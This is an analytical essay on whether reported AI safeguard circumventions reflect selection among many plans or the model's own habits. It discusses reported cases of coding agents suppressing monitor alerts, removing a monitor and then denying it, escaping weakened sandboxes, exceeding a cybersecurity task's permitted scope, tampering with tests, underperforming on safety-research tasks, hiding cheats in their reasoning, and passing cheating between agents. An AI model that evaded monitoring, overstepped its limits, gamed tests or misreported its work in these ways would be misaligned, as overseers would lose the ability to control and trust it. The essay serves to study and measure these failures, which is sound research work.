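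## Whether recorded safeguard circumventions are selection effects

A quantilizer gives little protection if harmful plans are common in its trusted distribution. Similarly, if an AI agent would try to get round a safeguard with the first plan it thought of, neither a lucky score nor a wide search explains a recorded incident in which it did so.

On this rival explanation, circumventions happen because the generator often proposes them. In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 used the loophole, the pool had to hold 693 plans before such a plan was more likely than not to win. If one plan in five used it, four plans would be enough, and if most did, one plan would be enough and the system wouldn't need to compare plans at all.

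A generator could have such a high loophole rate because it has goals of its own. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The generator might also repeat something that earned high scores in training, or misread an instruction. In all these cases, the plan is already common before any evaluator scores it.

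The rate also depends on the task, as Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, found when they gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. These are the shares of attempts in which the agents hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests:

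| Agent | 145 problems with fair tests | 9 problems with unfair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 22% |

Nobody chose these programs from a pool of finished ones. At least two of Claude Code's three hard-coded programs for the fair problems failed even the visible tests, so a selector that kept only passing programs would have discarded them. But the agents could run the tests and revise their programs, and an agent that keeps failing an unfair test may search for longer. The right-hand column also covers only nine problems, with four, three and two cases of cheating.

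Gabor and colleagues compared ten models in a common set-up and found no clear trend in hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. They caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks than those in their benchmark.

### What would tell the explanations apart

One test is whether the act recurs when the same agent gets the same task again. A plan that won because of noise that is redrawn on each run should usually lose the next time. An act caused by a loophole or by a habit of the generator should recur, so recurrence rules out luck but doesn't show which of these two is the cause.

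The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its misuse filters, took the other two. This concentration suggests that the generator matters, but the counts don't establish the models' relative rates, because one run can contain several actions and the models may have had different numbers of runs.

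The number of alternatives the system compared before it acted also matters, and is easy to confuse with the number of times people ran the system. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 reports workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million completions would produce a thousand cases, even if the agent never considered more than one plan. Companies and journalists then report the most alarming cases. The public record is therefore highly selected, but this selection happens after the agents have acted, so it can't have caused what they did.

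Checking whether a circumvention served the task can rule out selection as the explanation but can't confirm it. If the circumvention didn't raise the plan's score, selection on that score can't have favoured it, so the explanation lies in the generator. If it did raise the score, either selection or a habit of the generator could explain it. Anthropic says the workarounds it found were aimed at completing the user's task and not at any independent goal, which is consistent with both explanations.

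The most informative test is to retrain the model, keep the amount of search the same and see whether the circumvention rate changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, came close to this in 2025. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

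If a system always picked a covert plan when one was available, it would need about 35 candidates from the retrained o3 to get back to choosing covert plans 13% of the time. Retraining can therefore matter as much as a large change in the number of candidates. But OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, and rare serious failures remained.

Changing the instructions can also have a large effect. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes simulated cybersecurity tasks in which UK AISI checked whether models would attack targets outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Astra often identified the task's limits in its reasoning but exceeded them anyway. The behaviour became much less common, without retraining, when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out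 of scope.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the internal system that monitors for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a detailed account.

A researcher asked the first agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, to collect material from a Slack channel without posting anything there. The agent first concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent agreed. It then decided that the rule did cover them and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its warnings. The second agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, was assigned to copy part of an existing program. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it passed a looser version of that instruction to its subagent, and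 the new program ended up without a monitor. When the user asked, the second agent denied having removed it.

The behaviour recurred across two models and two tasks within a few days. OpenAI has also seen several cases of agents launching new deployments with monitoring turned off. Calculating a rate from these cases would require the number of similar tasks in which agents left monitoring alone.

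Nothing in these accounts suggests that either agent picked its plan from a large scored pool. Both considered whether to keep the safeguard, and according to a company statement in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". That looks more like a poor decision between two or three options than a wide search. The first agent also changed its mind, which suggests that it might have decided differently on another run.

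OpenAI plans to check this by resampling, which means restarting an agent many times from the same point and recording what it does. If 30 of 100 continuations weakened the monitor, the behavior would be common enough to explain the incident without selection among many runs. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 3%, and the incident might be a rare event that OpenAI saw because it runs so many agents.

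Both acts served the task on a literal reading of the instructions. Suppressing the alerts kept the agent's work from sending messages, and removing the monitor made the copy match the original. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it has no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to explain this way because it didn't help the migration. It might still have pleased an evaluator who saw only the conversation, so it doesn't prove that the model had a hidden goal.

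Another possibility is that the model failed to retain its instructions through a long job. In an account of an earlier problem with long-running agents, OpenAI says its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The loosened instruction in the Astra case resembles this problem, but OpenAI has not shown that it has the same cause.

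OpenAI also plans to test whether the agents specifically tend to evade monitoring, using pairs of tasks that differ in only one feature. For example, the program to be copied might lack a safety monitor in one task and an equally inconvenient component unrelated to safety in the other. If agents left out both components equally often, the problem would be careless copying.

OpenAI has already used a paired test on a different problem. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its finding that Astra met about 10% of hidden grading criteria when a coding task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when a matched task was framed as capabilities work. Selection for task success can't explain why a model would do worse under one label, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the label. The difference doesn't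 establish that Astra plans to sabotage safety work. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

OpenAI has not reported a retraining test for the monitoring cases. It has instructed the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. If incidents become rarer, the reviewer may simply be blocking them, so a useful count would have to include blocked attempts.

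### Claude models in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's sandbox figures offer a better comparison between models. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and Anthropic deliberately weakened one for this test. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

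| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is hard to explain by a change in what the task rewards, since escaping was the only way for any model to succeed in most scenarios. It also doesn't seem to reflect a loss of ability, since Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the known software flaws in Anthropic's test and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. If more capable systems always exploited more loopholes, Mythos 5.2 should have escaped more often. Anthropic's training probably made the newer model less likely to attempt an escape.

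The percentages don't prove this, because the amount of search in each run might also have changed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of reaching outside the sandbox each time it tries a new approach. It would do so in 39% of scenarios if it tried 50 approaches in each, but in only 3% if it tried three. A model that gave up sooner could therefore produce the same fall even if its chance of escaping on each try were unchanged. Ruling out that explanation would require the rate per attempt, or a comparison in which every model made the same number of attempts.

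Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If the model holds back when it suspects a test, the low figure is partly due to the test setting. The setting clearly matters for Mythos 5.1, which left the sandbox in 21% of these scenarios, whereas Anthropic found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The two figures count different acts, but breaking out is rarely the only way to succeed at an ordinary task.

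In some recorded incidents, it is unclear even what the model thought it was doing. Anthropic is investigating cybersecurity tests in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation would have had no reason to think it was attacking anyone real. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well. Those transcripts could show how often the models behaved this way when nothing went wrong, which a list of incidents leaves out.

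### How training turns a loophole into a habit

A model that uses a loophole on its first try may have learned it through selection during training. Suppose a developer repeatedly draws $N$ answers from a model, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to imitate the winners. If a share $p$ of the answers use a loophole that always wins, and the model imitates perfectly, the share after $k$ rounds is

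$$p_k = 1 - (1-p)^{N^k}$$

because each round raises the share of honest answers to the power $N$. With $N = 4$ and a loophole in one answer out of 1,000, the share reaches 6% after three rounds, 64% after five and 98% after six. Someone who then drew a single answer would probably see the loophole and might conclude that selection had nothing to do with it. Five rounds of choosing among four answers have the same effect here as one choice among 1,024.

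Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments show the same dependence on a starting rate and an advantage. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. When the grader accepted a trigger word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. But a low rate of grading errors at the start did not guarantee safety, because the rate could rise as the model learned. When the grader accepted answers that were only close to correct, it passed nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

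When the grader wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format, and their accuracy ended up about as high as with a perfect grader. Training can therefore also make a loophole rarer if the grader reliably marks it down.

Random errors did not stop a Qwen model from learning in one of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey. Trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, it still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Its starting score was 4.8%. (A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so this tolerance varies.)

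Loopholes in AI judges produced much stronger habits. One judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Another judge sometimes accepted empty answers. Training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model settled within about 170 steps on writing nothing. The different outcomes across runs suggest that chance affects whether a model finds a loophole, even though it repeats the loophole reliably once training has rewarded it.

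In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for 500 steps on hard programming tasks, using a test system with known weaknesses. They used a stricter test system to check which programs really worked. In one version, the models first learned about the test system from ordinary-looking documents, and their later instructions didn't mention cheating. All four models still learned to cheat. In another version, the instructions described the weaknesses and in some cases prohibited using them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

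Reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating. Llama and Gemma hid or disguised nearly all of their cheats in their reasoning, and the two Qwen models did so for about 30% of theirs, although training had not rewarded concealment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's loophole rate isn't fixed, because seeing another agent cheat can raise it without any further training. Hu and colleagues found that stronger models that hadn't learned to cheat in training could start cheating after exposure to small models that had.

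The size of the effect varied widely. Hu and colleagues showed each target model several programs that a cheating agent had written for other tasks, and counted how often the target cheated on its own task. One source agent's cheat looked like normal testing code, while the other's looked out of place.

| Target model | Normal-looking cheat, 3 examples | Normal-looking cheat, 10 examples | Out-of-place cheat, 10 examples |
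|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer and almost never copied either cheat, so ability alone doesn't determine how often a model copies them. Weaker models may rarely copy the cheats because they don't understand them. Source agents passed on almost no cheating unless they had both read the documents and gone through the reinforcement training.

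Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents, where each agent saw only the work of the one before it. Here selection plays a part again, because an agent passed on only programs that the weak tests had accepted. Let $k$ be the number of programs each agent sees, $\theta$ the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and $u$ the share of its attempts that pass when none is. While cheats are rare, and if agents never cheat without an example, each handover multiplies their share among the accepted programs by about

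$$\frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Suppose each agent sees five programs and $\theta$ is 10%. On easy tasks, where 90% of attempts pass, the factor is 0.56 and cheating dies out. On hard tasks, where 20% pass, the factor is 2.5 and cheating spreads. The agents are no more inclined to copy a cheat than before, but fewer honest programs pass the tests, so cheats make up a larger share of the programs passed on.

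In the experiments, honest programs generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after its original source had gone. In one set of chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as the chain went on, and it justified its cheats more often and more persuasively. Code review by either the programmer or a separate agent reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

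Agents can also cooperate in this way outside experiments. OpenAI wrote, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, that capable agents can now get around technical controls and "collaborate through unapproved channels". This statement describes coordination between agents, but it doesn't show that any of them learned to cheat by watching another.

### Loophole rate and selection together

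The generator and selection explanations combine in a simple way. Let $p$ be the loophole rate, which depends on the model's training and on its context, and let $w$ be the average chance that any one loophole plan wins among $N$ candidates. The chance that the system chooses a loophole plan is

$$N \, w \, p$$

As in the example of disabling a monitor, $w$ depends on how the evaluator scores the loophole. It is $1/N$ if the loophole doesn't affect the score and close to zero if the loophole lowers the score heavily. If loophole plans are rare but always win, the chance of selecting one is close to $Np$, so halving the loophole rate has the same effect as halving the number of candidates.

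Suppose a system ran a Claude model ten times on each of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and selected a run that reached outside the sandbox whenever there was one. If every scenario carried the same risk, the system would select such a run 99% of the time with Mythos 5 and 27% of the time with Mythos 5.2. Training would have made a large difference, but selection would have undone much of it.

The 27% is an upper limit. If Mythos 5.2 reaches outside on every run in 3.1% of the scenarios and never in the others, ten runs would give the same 3.1% as one. A single percentage for each model is consistent with both extremes, so finding out where Mythos 5.2 lies between them would require repeated runs of the same scenarios.
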